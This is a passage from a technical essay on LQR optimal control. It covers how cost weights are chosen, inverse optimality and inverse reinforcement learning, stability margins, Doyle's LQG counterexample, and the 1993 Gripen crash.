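The defence also gives only rough guidance on the weights. Athans suggests making them proportional to estimates of how strongly the system curves away from its linear model. The designer could instead calculate how much small deviations would add to the cost used in the first stage, and derive the weights from that. A large weight would then mean that a deviation adds a lot to that cost. However, the resulting matrices may not meet the conditions that the LQR requires, and the calculation ignores the effects of larger deviations. Athans acknowledges that designers have no generally accepted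 way of choosing the weights.

### A solvable problem

Friedland (1986), in *Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Control System Design*, tells students that minimising a quadratic integral is "rarely the true design objective". Engineers often cannot express the true objective mathematically, and when they can, finding the best controller is usually almost impossible. Friedland describes the quadratic cost as a compromise between a real problem that engineers cannot solve and a somewhat artificial one that they can solve easily, and tells designers not to feel guilty about it.

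One benefit of minimising a quadratic cost is that it settles the gains. A designer who only specifies how fast each mode of the closed loop should decay and oscillate has given one number for each state. That is enough for a system with a single input, but the 11-state helicopter model has 33 gains, so 11 numbers leave many of them undetermined. Friedland calls this freedom an "embarrassment of riches". Minimising a cost picks out one value for every gain. It also gives engineers a reasonable first design while they learn how fast an unfamiliar system ought to be. Neither benefit requires the right cost. Any suitable Q and R would settle all 33 gains.

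Friedland's account of the control weight partly resembles Athans's defence. Engineers penalise the input mainly to keep the actuator from *saturating*, or reaching its maximum output. They may not object to saturation itself, since running the actuator at its maximum often gives the fastest response. But the linear analysis no longer applies when the actuator saturates, and a system that should be stable according to that analysis may become unstable. A heavy enough control weight keeps the system in the range where the engineer's predictions hold.

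Friedland recommends choosing the weights by the usual trial and error, in which the engineer tries a dozen or more pairs of matrices and keeps the gains whose response comes closest to the design objectives. The minimised costs play no part in this choice, and comparing them would make no sense because each pair of matrices defines a different cost function.

Ben Recht, a researcher in machine learning and optimisation at Berkeley, reached similar conclusions in early 2026 while teaching a graduate seminar on feedback. In *Maximum Principles* (Recht, 2026), he compares optimal control with PID control, a simpler method that computes a command from the error, the error's accumulated total and its rate of change. A PID designer starts with this form of controller and tunes its parameters, called gains. In optimal control, the designer starts with the few kinds of optimisation problem that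 computers can solve and has to express the task as one of them, which gives a problem "close enough to what you really want". Recht adds that designers can often restate PID tuning as an optimal control problem, which helps those who find costs more intuitive than gains.

A week later, Recht, in *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), described optimal control as scaffolding for engineering design. Someone who has to tune several PID loops at once would probably rather adjust a Q and an R than a few dozen gains with no clear relation to each other. The weights let them navigate a huge parameter space, at least locally. Recht rejects the larger claim that optimal control is a universal method for making decisions, because most problems of any complexity can't be solved exactly. In practice, robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes, while optimal control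 gives "a false sense of interpretability and rigor".

The complaint about interpretability is partly right. Weights look like measures of how much each quantity matters to the engineer, and a reader who found 64 and 4 in the file for the revised cart would reasonably infer tolerances that nobody had. Engineers can still interpret *changes* in the weights to some extent, since heavier penalties on errors usually give faster corrections, but the slow tail in the last row of the X-15 table shows that even this rule needs checking.

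The mathematics is exact, but it proves only that no other controller has a lower J, so it does not show that the controller is good. Engineers who follow Friedland's advice and compare the responses with the design objectives do not rely on that proof, so Recht's warning matters most when people skip the comparison.

### Preference, stand-in or search parameter

An engineer may use a cost function in one of three ways. It may express a preference, with weights that give the rate at which the engineer would trade one quantity for another, and these weights can be false. The cost function may instead stand in for an objective that is too hard to optimise directly, and its value then depends on how well the resulting controller does on the real objective. Or the weights may be search parameters, which are neither true nor false and only need to lead to good controllers.

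An electric motor can come close to the first case. Suppose the cart's motor loses energy as heat in its windings. The current is proportional to the force u, and the rate of heating is proportional to the square of the current, so the integral of u² is proportional to the energy lost. If the cart's owner also loses money whenever the cart is away from its target position, at a rate that grows with the square of the distance, then one ratio of q₁ to r is correct. The owner could calculate it from the electricity bill and the accounts, and would have no reason to change it just because another ratio gave a smoother response.

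The cost function can most plausibly represent money in economics and management, where, for example, a company can estimate what it loses by holding too much stock or running short. Athans directs readers in management science to a book by Holt and colleagues that makes specific suggestions for choosing the weights. A quadratic penalty centred on the ideal stock level is still an approximation, because it treats a shortage of 100 items the same as a surplus of 100, and the shortage may cost far more in lost customers than the surplus costs in storage.

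A controller for nanomechanical experiments shows how far physics can determine the weights. Mlynář, Berndorfer and colleagues (2026), in *FPGA-based LQG controller and hardware-in-the-loop simulator implementation for nanomechanical systems*, built it for systems such as levitated particles, which random disturbances keep in motion. Experimenters often want to cool such a particle, which means taking energy out of its oscillation. For an oscillator of mass m and natural frequency Ω, the mechanical energy is (m/2)(Ω²x² + v²), a weighted sum of squares. Mlynář and colleagues use these weights as the default for Q. The controller's estimator also needs noise variances, which are physical quantities that experimenters can in principle measure.

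Energy fixes the relative weights on position and velocity but not R, which the user of the software chooses. For an undamped oscillator under gentle control, the optimal law with energy weights is almost pure damping, so the controller mainly pushes against the velocity. The damping is proportional to 1/√r, so cutting r to a quarter doubles it. The user can also change Q, for example to cool one direction of motion more than the others.

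The energy interpretation fails in one of their own demonstrations, where the particle sits on a saddle-shaped potential and tends to slide away in one direction. Sliding away lowers its potential energy, so a cost that measured the true energy would favour letting the particle go. Such a cost would also violate the condition that Q must never assign a negative cost. The software therefore gives displacement a positive weight in that direction too. This is sensible, since the experimenter wants the particle to stay, but the cost no longer measures the particle's mechanical energy.

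Fuel use is a good test of how well a quadratic cost stands in for the real objective, because here the real objective has a formula. A simple thruster burns fuel in proportion to its thrust, so total consumption depends on the integral of |u|, while the LQR penalises the integral of u². For example, a small spacecraft might start at rest half a metre from its docking point, with the same equations of motion as the cart. The regulator from the previous section, with weights 4, 1 and 0.25, brings it to within 1 cm in about 2.2 s. The spacecraft could instead accelerate at 2 m/s² for 0.12 s, coast, and brake for another 0.12 s.

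| Manoeuvre | Time | Largest acceleration | Integral of \|u\| (fuel) | Integral of u² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 2.2 s | 2 m/s² | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Burn, coast and brake | 2.2 s | 2 m/s² | 0.48 | 0.96 |

The second manoeuvre saves about 40% of the fuel, but by the quadratic measure it uses two thirds more control. An operator who cares mainly about fuel should not use the quadratic measure as a stand-in for it. An operator with plenty of fuel might still prefer the regulator, because it keeps correcting the course if something disturbs the spacecraft, and a burn planned in advance does not. When the real objective has no formula, which Friedland says is common, nobody can calculate the loss this way, so someone has to judge whether the result is good enough.

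Reynolds and Rynaski used weights as search parameters in their second example, a large flexible rocket. Its controller had to stabilise the rocket, hold its attitude, limit the angle of attack in wind, limit drift from the planned path and respect the limits of the swivelling engine. They acknowledged that a quadratic cost could not express all of this, and penalised only the attitude error and the engine deflection. After several runs they chose a weight ratio of 10 because it gave a good compromise between the speed of the response and the peak engine deflection. They relied on earlier experience with rockets to recognise a good compromise. They never claimed that an attitude error of 1° is exactly as bad as an engine deflection of 3.2°, which the ratio would imply if it expressed a preference.

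The same cost also reflected a preference. Reynolds and Rynaski included attitude error because they wanted the rocket to point the right way, and they left out the bending of its structure because they had no interest in damping it. Their choice of variables therefore expressed what they wanted, even though the ratio of the weights was freely tuned and was not itself a preference.

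## What does "optimal" mean when the weights are free?

If engineers can choose any weights, calling a controller optimal only means that it minimises the cost for some Q and R. This is a weak claim, although it does rule out some controllers, which Kalman identified in 1964. Many poor controllers are still optimal in this sense, and if the cost can also include products of state and control, every linear feedback law is optimal for some cost.

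### Kalman's inverse problem

The *inverse problem* is to find the costs, if any, that a given controller minimises. Bellman and Kalaba solved a few simple cases in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963). A year later, Kalman's *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* gave a general answer for linear systems with one input and a quadratic cost.

The answer depends on a quantity called the *return difference*. Suppose someone cuts the wire that carries commands to the cart's motor and feeds a steady oscillation of size 1 into the motor's end. The cart moves, the sensors measure its state, and the controller computes a command, which arrives at the other end of the cut. The return difference is the signal that went in minus the signal that came back. It is a complex number because the returning signal usually differs from the original in size and timing.

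When an oscillation is added to the motor's command with the wire intact, the total command, including the controller's reaction, is that oscillation divided by the return difference. Feedback therefore does not enlarge the oscillation when the return difference has a magnitude of at least 1.

Kalman proved that, under mild technical conditions, a stabilising feedback law for a system with one input is optimal for some Q and R exactly when its return difference has a magnitude of at least 1 at every frequency. The same inequality gives the regulator its good stability margins.

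The cart is simple enough to check by hand. For an oscillation of frequency ω, in radians per second, integrating over time is the same as dividing by jω, where j is the square root of −1. An acceleration of size 1 therefore produces a velocity of 1/(jω) and a position of −1/ω². The controller multiplies these by −k₂ and −k₁, so the return difference is

F = 1 − k₁/ω² + k₂/(jω)

and its squared magnitude is

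|F|² = 1 + (k₂² − 2k₁)/ω² + k₁²/ω⁴

At high frequencies the last term is much smaller than the middle one, so |F| can stay at or above 1 only if k₂² ≥ 2k₁. If this holds, neither of the added terms is negative, and |F| is at least 1 at every frequency. Since the damping ratio ζ is k₂/(2√k₁), the condition is equivalent to ζ ≥ 1/√2, or about 0.71. Solving the cart's Riccati equation gave the same lower limit.

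The weights can be recovered in the same way. Substituting the formulas for the optimal gains turns the squared magnitude into

|F|² = 1 + (q₂/r)/ω² + (q₁/r)/ω⁴

The weights cannot be negative, so every optimal cart controller passes the test. Conversely, any pair of gains that passes is optimal for weights that satisfy q₁/r = k₁² and q₂/r = k₂² − 2k₁.

### Three controllers for the cart

Suppose the cart again starts at rest 0.5 m from the mark and may accelerate at no more than 2 m/s², but the customer now only needs it to stay within 2.5 cm of the mark. The table compares three controllers for this job.

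| k₁, k₂ | k₂² − 2k₁ | ζ | Time to stay within 2.5 cm | q₁, q₂ when r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3.46 | 4 | 0.87 | 1.9 s | 16, 4 |
| 4, 2.77 | −0.33 | 0.69 | 1.4 s | none |
| 0.01, 10 | 99.98 | 50 | 50 minutes | 0.0001, 99.98 |

The first is the Bryson's rule design with all its weights multiplied by four. It passes Kalman's test and performs well.

The second controller fails the test but is better for this customer. Its overshoot just fits inside the 2.5 cm band, and no linear feedback law that respects the acceleration limit is noticeably faster. Its return difference drops below 1 only at frequencies above 7 rad/s, where the feedback enlarges disturbances by less than 0.1%. It would be optimal only if q₂ were negative, which would mean rewarding high cart speed. Insisting on an optimal controller would make little difference here, since the fastest one that passes the test takes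 1.46 s instead of 1.43 s.

The third controller easily passes the theorem's test but is useless. It is optimal for a cost that puts little weight on the cart's position and a large weight on its velocity. Nobody wants to minimize that cost, but the theorem only requires that some Q and R exist for which the controller is optimal.

### Using the test to exclude bad controllers

Kalman's condition still excludes every unstable controller and, for the cart, every controller that oscillates a lot before settling. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (Palan, McCauley and colleagues, 2020) uses the condition to learn controllers from an expert's demonstrations.

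The usual method, *policy fitting*, chooses the gains that best reproduce the expert's commands. With only a few noisy demonstrations, those gains may not even stabilise the system. Palan and colleagues therefore added the requirement that the gains be optimal for some Q and R. This also works for systems with several inputs. Once the gains are fixed, the equations that connect them to P, Q and R are linear in those three matrices, and a computer can efficiently check whether suitable matrices exist. Searching for the gains and the matrices together is harder, and the team's method finds only approximate solutions.

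One test used random systems with four states and two inputs. Ordinary policy fitting sometimes produced controllers with infinite cost, while the constrained method never did. The test suited the constraint because the simulated expert used an LQR controller with noise added to its commands. An expert who drove the cart like the table's second controller would not satisfy the constraint exactly, though an optimal controller could come very close to matching that expert.

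Many costs fit the same controller, so Palan and colleagues aimed only for a stable controller that performed well and did not treat the weights they found as the expert's preferences.

### Products of state and control

Q and R penalise the state and the control separately, but a more general quadratic cost also includes products of the two, such as position times acceleration. *Optimality of linear control systems* (Kreindler and Jameson, 1972) showed that every linear state-feedback law is optimal for some cost of this kind. It extended the result to controllers with internal dynamics by letting the cost include derivatives of the control.

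The cart's second controller shows why. Consider the cost

∫ (u + 4p + 2.77v)² dt

The cost (u + 4p + 2.77v)² is never negative, and it is zero when u = −4p − 2.77v, which is the second controller's law. Expanding the square gives terms in pu and vu, which a cost built only from Q and R cannot include. The same construction works for any gains, because the cost just penalises departures from the controller the engineer already had.

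Even a controller that makes a system unstable can be optimal for some cost. Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, give an example in which the state x becomes 0.9x + 0.1u at each step, so it shrinks by 10% per step when u = 0. The law u = 2x makes it grow by 10% instead. Under the cost (u − 2x)², this law has zero cost at every step, so no other law can do better. If the state also has to return to zero, the best law is about u = 0.09x, which lets the state shrink by roughly 9% per step.

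Zanon and Bemporad also prove that every stabilising law is optimal for some cost in which every nonzero combination of state and control adds a positive amount. This positivity requirement therefore doesn't exclude any stabilising law, as long as the cost can include products of state and control.

They constructed such costs for an engineer who already has a well-tuned linear controller and wants to add model predictive control (MPC) only to enforce limits. The engineer can compute a cost for which the existing controller is optimal and give it to the MPC software, which then reproduces the old behaviour whenever no limit applies. Infinitely many costs would work, and Zanon and Bemporad choose one whose matrix has the smallest possible ratio between its largest and smallest eigenvalues, because this reduces numerical errors. The weights then reflect numerical convenience rather than how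 much anyone minds a control error.

The choice of cost function can still affect behaviour when a limit applies. The controller can then no longer follow the old control law, and two cost functions that previously gave the same commands may lead to different compromises. One version of the method lets the engineer adjust the compromise.

Cross-product terms in the cost can also improve a design. Grimble (1979), in *Optimal control of linear systems with crossproduct weighting*, points out that they allow a wider range of transient responses, because the return difference no longer has to satisfy the classical inequality. The cart's second controller produces one of these additional responses.

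### Different weights, same gains

Even when the cost has no products of state and control, many choices of Q and R can give the same controller. Multiplying both by the same number doesn't change the controller (see the first section), and Q can also be changed in ways other than rescaling without affecting it.

With the first controller's original weights, q₁ = 4, q₂ = 1 and r = 0.25, the cost penalises 4p² + v² + 0.25u². Adding 4pv to this expression does not change which controller is best among those that bring the cart to the mark. Since velocity is the rate of change of position, 2pv is the rate of change of p², and the integral of 4pv is twice the final value of p² minus twice its initial value. All these controllers end with p = 0, so the extra term adds the same amount, −2p₀², to each one's cost, where p₀ is the starting position.

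With the extra term, the penalty on the state is 4p² + 4pv + v², which equals (2p + v)². Subtracting 4pv instead gives (2p − v)². The table shows the results for all three penalties. The last column is for an MPC controller that continually replans but looks only half a second ahead and does not penalise where the cart ends up.

| Penalty on the state | Lowest cost from 0.5 m | Gains, looking ahead forever | Gains, looking 0.5 s ahead |
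|---|---|---|---|
| 4p² + v² | 0.87 | 4, 3.46 | 1.6, 1.9 |
| (2p + v)² | 0.37 | 4, 3.46 | 3.7, 2.8 |
| (2p − v)² | 1.37 | 4, 3.46 | −1.8, 0.6 |

The penalty (2p + v)² is the reasonable one from the earlier example of output weighting. The penalty (2p − v)² is zero when the cart moves away from the mark at a speed proportional to its distance, but the regulator still brings the cart back in exactly the same way. This is because moving away needs ever larger accelerations, which the control term penalizes too heavily. Someone who tried to infer the designer's wishes from this second cost would wrongly conclude that the designer wanted the cart to move away.

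The costs are equivalent only if the cart eventually reaches the mark. With a horizon of half a second it has not yet arrived, so the final value of p² matters. Subtracting 4pv then rewards ending far from the mark, and the controller with the third penalty pushes the cart away.

Yu, Ni and Jiang (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics*, prove that linear systems with fewer independent inputs than states generally have this kind of ambiguity. In their problems, which have a fixed end time and a separate *terminal penalty* on the final state, one can always change Q and the terminal penalty together so that the total cost changes only by an amount that depends on the starting state. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, gave general conditions for two costs to produce the same feedback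 law, including for nonlinear systems.

A cost with no linear terms and no products of state and control gives a linear control law. The gains of that law cannot identify all the cost's independent weights if there are more weights than gains, as Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026) point out in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*. For the 11-state helicopter model, Q has 66 independent entries and R has six. Fixing the overall scale leaves 71 unknown weights, with only 33 gains to identify them.

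An observer can avoid this problem by assuming a simpler cost. If Q is diagonal, for example, the cart's two gains determine both weight ratios exactly. But the gains provide no evidence that Q is diagonal, since each of the three penalties in the table fits them perfectly.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Machine learning has its own version of the inverse problem. In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studied how to recover a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. Possible uses include learning a skill from an expert and finding out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is maximising.

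They could have copied the expert's policy directly. But they wrote that the reward function "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior" (quoted in the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A driver's route through a city might take thousands of instructions to describe, while the reward could be little more than arriving soon and avoiding collisions. Unlike the instructions, the reward could also help in a new city.

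Ng and Russell's main difficulty was that many reward functions make the same policy optimal, which they called *degeneracy*. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. (The LQR excludes this by requiring R to be positive definite.) Their algorithms choose a reward that separates the observed policy from its alternatives as clearly as possible. This is a sensible choice, but it does not show that the expert has that reward. A later approach, inverse reward design, starts from a designer's written reward function instead of from behaviour.

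The extra term 4pv in the cart's cost has a close counterpart here. Suppose every state has a number, called a *potential*, and the change in potential is added to the reward at each step. With suitable discounting of later rewards, these additions cancel except for an amount that depends only on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. For the cart, the potential is a multiple of p².

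Mistakes can make the reward easier to identify. If an agent chooses better actions more often but not always, the frequencies of its choices show how much better one action is than another. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both present theorems showing that such an agent's behaviour determines the reward, except for the choice of potential, if the environment's dynamics and the degree of randomness are known. The second work adds that behaviour reveals nothing about actions the agent never takes. More data of the same kind will not determine the potential.

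### When behaviour does identify the cost

A fixed end time can provide more information, because a regulator's gains usually change as the end approaches and less time is left to benefit from a correction. A recording of the whole run therefore contains many sets of gains instead of one.

Yu and colleagues show that such recordings can identify both the cost and the system's own dynamics. The runs must start from enough different states, and the gains must vary enough to separate the effect of the inputs from the system's natural motion. The observer must also fix the overall scale of the weights and know that the terminal penalty is a particular multiple of Q. Any permissible change in Q and R must also violate the optimality equations, which the team checks by calculating a number that must be greater than zero. When it is close to zero, small measurement errors can cause large errors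 in the recovered weights.

The observer must know the form of the terminal penalty, because if it could be any matrix, changes in it could again offset changes in Q, and the ambiguity would return. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also relies on prior knowledge. In one result, the observer already knows Q and the terminal penalty and has to find only R. R is then unique exactly when the rows of the gain matrix, one for each input, are linearly independent over the run.

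All of these results assume that the observed controller minimises a quadratic cost. Holdridge's helicopter controller no longer minimised its original cost after he halved some of its gains in flight. An observer who fitted a new cost to the altered gains would have learned nothing about why he changed them.

An incorrect cost function can still give useful predictions. Jin and colleagues tested this on a system with the same dynamics as the cart, whose controller updated its command every 0.2 s and planned 2 s ahead. The observer knew everything except Q. Q has three unknown entries but the controller has only two gains, so the observations could not determine Q, and the Q that the team recovered was wrong even with noise-free data. They used it to predict the controller's commands in 1,000 new states with shorter planning horizons, and compared these predictions with those made by keeping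 the old gains.

| Planning horizon | Mean error with the recovered cost | Mean error with the old gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 s | 0.38 | 1.86 |

The recovered cost did much better than the fixed gains because minimising it over the new horizon gives gains suited to that horizon. This supports Ng and Russell's hope that an inferred objective will be useful in new situations, but a perfect fit to the old behaviour doesn't guarantee that it will be. In the earlier example, (2p − v)² fitted the cart's original gains perfectly, but minimising it over a shorter horizon pushed the cart away from the mark.

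## Why is it usually safe to design with wrong weights?

Designing with wrong weights is usually safe because the engineer's main protections do not depend on the weights being right. Any admissible Q and R give a controller that stabilizes the model. If the sensors measure the whole state, the controller also tolerates large errors in the strength and timing of its actuators, but this tolerance can disappear when an estimator has to supply some of the state. The engineer can also change the weights in small steps with almost no effort, and can test every controller before using it on real hardware.

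### Stability on the model

An optimal controller brings the model to rest because the remaining cost keeps falling. The lowest attainable cost from state x is xᵀPx. As the system runs, this cost falls at the rate xᵀQx + uᵀRu, which is never negative. It stops falling only when the control and every penalised part of the state have reached zero, and the conditions on Q require the other parts to decay to zero on their own.

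This argument works for weights of any size. The useless cart controller in the previous section had a velocity weight about a million times its position weight, yet it still brought the cart to the mark. An engineer who misjudges a weight by a factor of a thousand gets a cart that moves too slowly or strains its motor, and can see this in a simulation.

The argument does assume that the actuators can deliver any command. Suppose the system is ẋ = x + u, where x grows without control and u must stay between −1 and 1. Once x exceeds 1, it keeps growing even if the controller applies u = −1. No choice of weights can prevent this, and the LQR calculation doesn't account for the limit.

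### Why the margins are large

The margins follow from Kalman's inequality, under which the return difference of an LQR controller has a magnitude of at least 1 at every frequency. The return difference is 1 − T, where T is the signal that comes back round the loop when a signal of size 1 goes in. So T is always at a distance of at least 1 from the point 1 in the complex plane.

Suppose the motor pushes β times as hard as the model assumes, so that the returning signal is βT. The closed loop reaches the edge of instability when the returning signal equals the one that went in, because the oscillation then sustains itself. This requires T = 1/β. But T is always at least 1 away from the point 1, so it can't be a real number between 0 and 2. The closed loop therefore stays stable for every β above ½, which means the motor can be any amount stronger than the model assumes, or almost 50% weaker.

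If the motor has the right strength but responds late, the lag rotates T around the origin without changing its size, so it can only move T onto the point 1 at a frequency where T has size 1. There, the points 0, 1 and T form a triangle with two sides of length 1 and a third side of at least 1. The angle at the origin is then at least 60°, the angle in an equilateral triangle, so any extra lag below 60° is harmless.

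MIT's lecture notes *Deterministic LQR* (2010) derive these margins from the same inequality and call them very large by the standards of classical control. MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) gives a more general condition that covers both kinds of error at once. If the motor delivers g times its assumed strength and its response lags by an angle φ, the loop stays stable as long as g cos φ is greater than ½. With a lag of 45°, for example, the motor must deliver at least 71% of its assumed strength.

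Neither margin can be made larger and still hold for every LQR controller. For ẋ = x + u, the optimal gain is 1 + √(1 + q/r), and the closed loop is stable if β times this gain is greater than 1. As q approaches zero, the gain approaches 2, so the lower limit on β approaches ½ and the phase margin approaches 60°. The cart has more room for gain reduction, since it stays stable for any positive β.

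The guarantee holds only if the controller receives the whole state and the cost has no products of state and control. Bernhardsson and Åström also state the second condition in *Control System Design*. Without it there could be no guarantee, because every stabilising law, even one that leaves the system barely stable, is optimal for some cost with such products. *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators* (Safonov and Athans, 1977) extended the result to systems with several inputs and showed that these regulators also tolerate large errors that are nonlinear or change over time. If each actuator has its own independent error, the figures of ½ and 60° require a diagonal R.

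The margins depend little on sensible weights, as an example from the 2026 MIT lecture shows. The lecture's design for a device that holds an object in the air with a magnet sets Q to zero and R to 1. This cost function does not penalise the object's position, and minimising it over stabilising controllers gives the one that uses the least effort. Multiplying that controller's gains by three gives a phase margin of just over 80°. A controller that uses only the position error and its rate of change has a margin of less than 30° with a similar peak effort. Another, designed by choosing the closed loop's modes directly, has about 70°.

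The guarantee is limited even when the sensors measure the full state. A faster loop can have the same phase margin and still tolerate less delay, as the cart's delay limits showed.

Fast vibrations that the model leaves out can also cause trouble. The loop should respond very little at those frequencies, but Harvey and colleagues point out that the loop gain of an LQR controller falls only in inverse proportion to frequency, which is often too slow to meet the specifications. A filter makes the gain fall faster but reduces the gain and phase margins.

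### Small steps and cheap trials

The optimal gains vary continuously with the weights, as long as the weights remain admissible, so a small revision to the weights has a small effect on the gains. Many other optimisation problems lack this property. Suppose a number x should be close to both 0 and 1. With the penalty q(x − 1)² + rx², the best choice is q/(q + r), which changes smoothly with the weights. With the penalty q|x − 1| + r|x|, the best choice is 1 if q is larger than r and 0 if q is smaller, so when the weights are nearly equal, a tiny revision can move the answer from 0 to 1.

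For the cart with weights 4, 1 and 0.25, increasing the position weight by 10% raises k₁ by 4.9%, k₂ by 1.6% and the natural frequency by 2.4%. The damping ratio barely changes. An engineer who tries this change can therefore predict roughly what a second one will do.

A small change in a weight can still make a measurement of the motion jump. The cart with weights 4, 0.44 and 0.25 overshoots by almost exactly 2% and settles in 1.8 s. If the engineer reduces the velocity weight very slightly, the overshoot leaves the 2% band and the settling time jumps to about 2.5 s. The two motions look the same on a plot, but an engineer who looks only at the settling time could wrongly conclude that the motion is very sensitive to the weight.

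Wrong weights are usually safe to try because designers can test them in simulation. A computer can solve the Riccati equation for a helicopter model and simulate the result within seconds, and a bad controller puts no real helicopter at risk. Harvey and colleagues listed inexpensive designs and rapid iteration among the original attractions of optimal control. Trying the same number of controllers in flight would be slow and dangerous.

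The engineer also judges each controller by specifications that the optimiser never used, so badly wrong weights show up in the results. This protection is weaker than it looks because the tests usually use the same model as the design. Someone who tries 50 sets of weights and keeps the one with the best simulated response has chosen weights that suit that model, including its errors.

### When an estimator supplies the state

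When the sensors do not measure every state, engineers usually estimate the states with a *Kalman filter*, which runs a copy of the model alongside the real system. The filter gives the copy the same commands and continually corrects it using the difference between the measured and predicted outputs. Engineers call a regulator with such a filter an LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) controller. Its gains minimise the average cost when the disturbances and sensor noise have the assumed strengths.

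Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked whether this combination keeps any guaranteed margins. The abstract reads, in full, "There are none." Doyle wrote the two-page note for the Honeywell programme and proved the point with a system of two states:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

ẋ₂ = x₂ + mu + w

y = x₁ + v

Both states grow without control. The random disturbance w has strength σ, and the sensor measures only x₁, with noise v of strength 1. The actuator's true gain is m, and the controller is designed for m = 1.

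The cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so q is the performance weight. The optimal controller multiplies the sum of the two estimated states by f and reverses the sign. The optimal filter corrects each estimate by d times the prediction error. Doyle gives both numbers:

f = 2 + √(4 + q)

d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

The closed loop has four states, two real and two estimated, and a polynomial of degree four determines its stability. Every coefficient of the polynomial has to be positive. Only the last two depend on m:

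d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df

1 + (1 − m)df

With q = σ = 60, both f and d are 2 + √64 = 10, and the coefficients are 16 + 200(m − 1) and 1 + 100(1 − m). The second reaches zero at m = 1.01, so an actuator that is 1% too strong makes the system unstable. The first reaches zero at m = 0.92, a fall of 8%, but the system becomes unstable slightly before that because positive coefficients are necessary for stability but not sufficient. The complete Routh–Hurwitz test, a standard check on such polynomials, gives a lower limit of a 7% fall.

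The table shows the effect of the performance weight with σ fixed at 60. For comparison, it includes the same regulator with sensors for both states, which becomes unstable only if m falls below 2/f.

| Performance weight q | Controller gain f | Both states measured: tolerable change in m | With the filter: tolerable change in m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.2 | −61% to unlimited | −8.6% to +1.9% |
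| 60 | 10 | −80% to unlimited | −7.0% to +1.0% |
| 600 | 26.6 | −92% to unlimited | −5.6% to +0.38% |
| 6,000 | 79.5 | −97% to unlimited | −5.0% to +0.13% |

Heavier performance weights make the regulator more tolerant when it has full measurements but less tolerant when it uses the filter. Larger values of σ also shrink the upward tolerance, which is 1/(df). Doyle notes that engineers had often regarded both changes, a smaller relative control weight and a larger assumed disturbance, as ways to make a design less sensitive, but in this example they make it more sensitive.

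The trouble arises because the filter uses the nominal gain to predict the effect of every command. If the actuator is slightly stronger than nominal, the predictions are wrong, and the controller reacts to the wrong estimates with large gains. The closed loop is stable at m = 1, so the engineer has to simulate other values of m to see the problem.

Tuning q and σ cannot solve the problem either. Both f and d are always greater than 4, so even with the safest weights the tolerable increase is less than 1/16, or 6.25%, which is unacceptably small.

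The loss of margin is often milder. In an example from UC Berkeley (2016), a regulator with full measurements has an unlimited gain margin and a phase margin of 65.5°. With an estimator, the loop gain can triple before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is 32.8°, just inside the range that Åström and Murray consider reasonable. But Doyle adds that examples with arbitrarily small margins are easy to construct, even for systems that are stable without control, so engineers have to check the margins of each LQG design.

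### Restoring the margins with false noise

Doyle suggested that an engineer might recover some robustness by giving up the filter's optimality. In the resulting method, *loop transfer recovery*, the engineer designs the filter with a fictitious disturbance that enters the system in the same place as the control. Harvey and colleagues report that as this disturbance becomes stronger, the margins approach those of the regulator with full measurements.

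The method works because the filter is now designed as if commands had unpredictable effects. The new filter uses the measurements to correct its predictions more strongly, so an error in the actuator's gain does less harm. However, the estimate is less accurate, because stronger corrections also let in more sensor noise.

The next table shows the method applied to Doyle's system with q = σ = 60. The last column gives the root-mean-square error in the estimate of x₂, the unmeasured state, under the real disturbance and sensor noise.

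| Strength of the fictitious disturbance | Tolerable change in m | Error in the estimate of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7% to +1% | 4.5 |
| 100 | −26% to +9% | 7.8 |
| 10,000 | −59% to +55% | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | −73% to +211% | 113 |

With a fictitious disturbance of 10,000, the actuator can be 50% weaker or 50% stronger than expected, but the estimate of x₂ is more than five times less accurate. Because the controller multiplies the estimates by 10, much of the extra error becomes needless actuator movement. The engineer must decide how much of this to accept. Full recovery is also generally impossible for systems that first respond in the wrong direction, such as an aircraft that briefly sinks when the pilot pulls up.

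The fictitious disturbance is another deliberately false number, like the gust strength that Holdridge used for the helicopter. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Loop Transfer Recovery* says that simply combining a regulator and a Kalman filter may give good results when the engineer knows the real noise and disturbances well. It still advises against doing so, partly because of the missing guarantee.

### The Gripen crash in Stockholm

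Design checks can also miss a dangerous flaw, as they did with the JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter built by Saab. On 8 August 1993, the first production aircraft crashed on the island of Långholmen during a display at the Stockholm Water Festival. The pilot ejected unhurt. About 15 people on the ground reported injuries. Most were fairly minor, but one woman spent about three weeks in hospital with burns. The main source is *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the official inquiry by Sweden's accident investigation board, Statens haverikommission.

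The inquiry's account of the cause does not identify the method Saab used to calculate the control gains, so there is no basis for calling the crash a failure of the LQR. The crash does show that a design needs to be checked, whatever method produced it.

The Gripen is aerodynamically unstable, so its computer has to move the control surfaces constantly to keep it flying, and the pilot steers with the same surfaces. As the pilot rolled out of a slow left turn, the stick briefly reached its limit, and the surfaces fell behind the commands even though they were moving as fast as they could. The aircraft therefore responded later than the pilot expected, so the pilot's corrections came at the wrong moments and made the motion worse, a problem called *pilot-induced oscillation*. Within about 2.5 seconds, the pitching had grown so large that the aircraft stalled, too low to recover.

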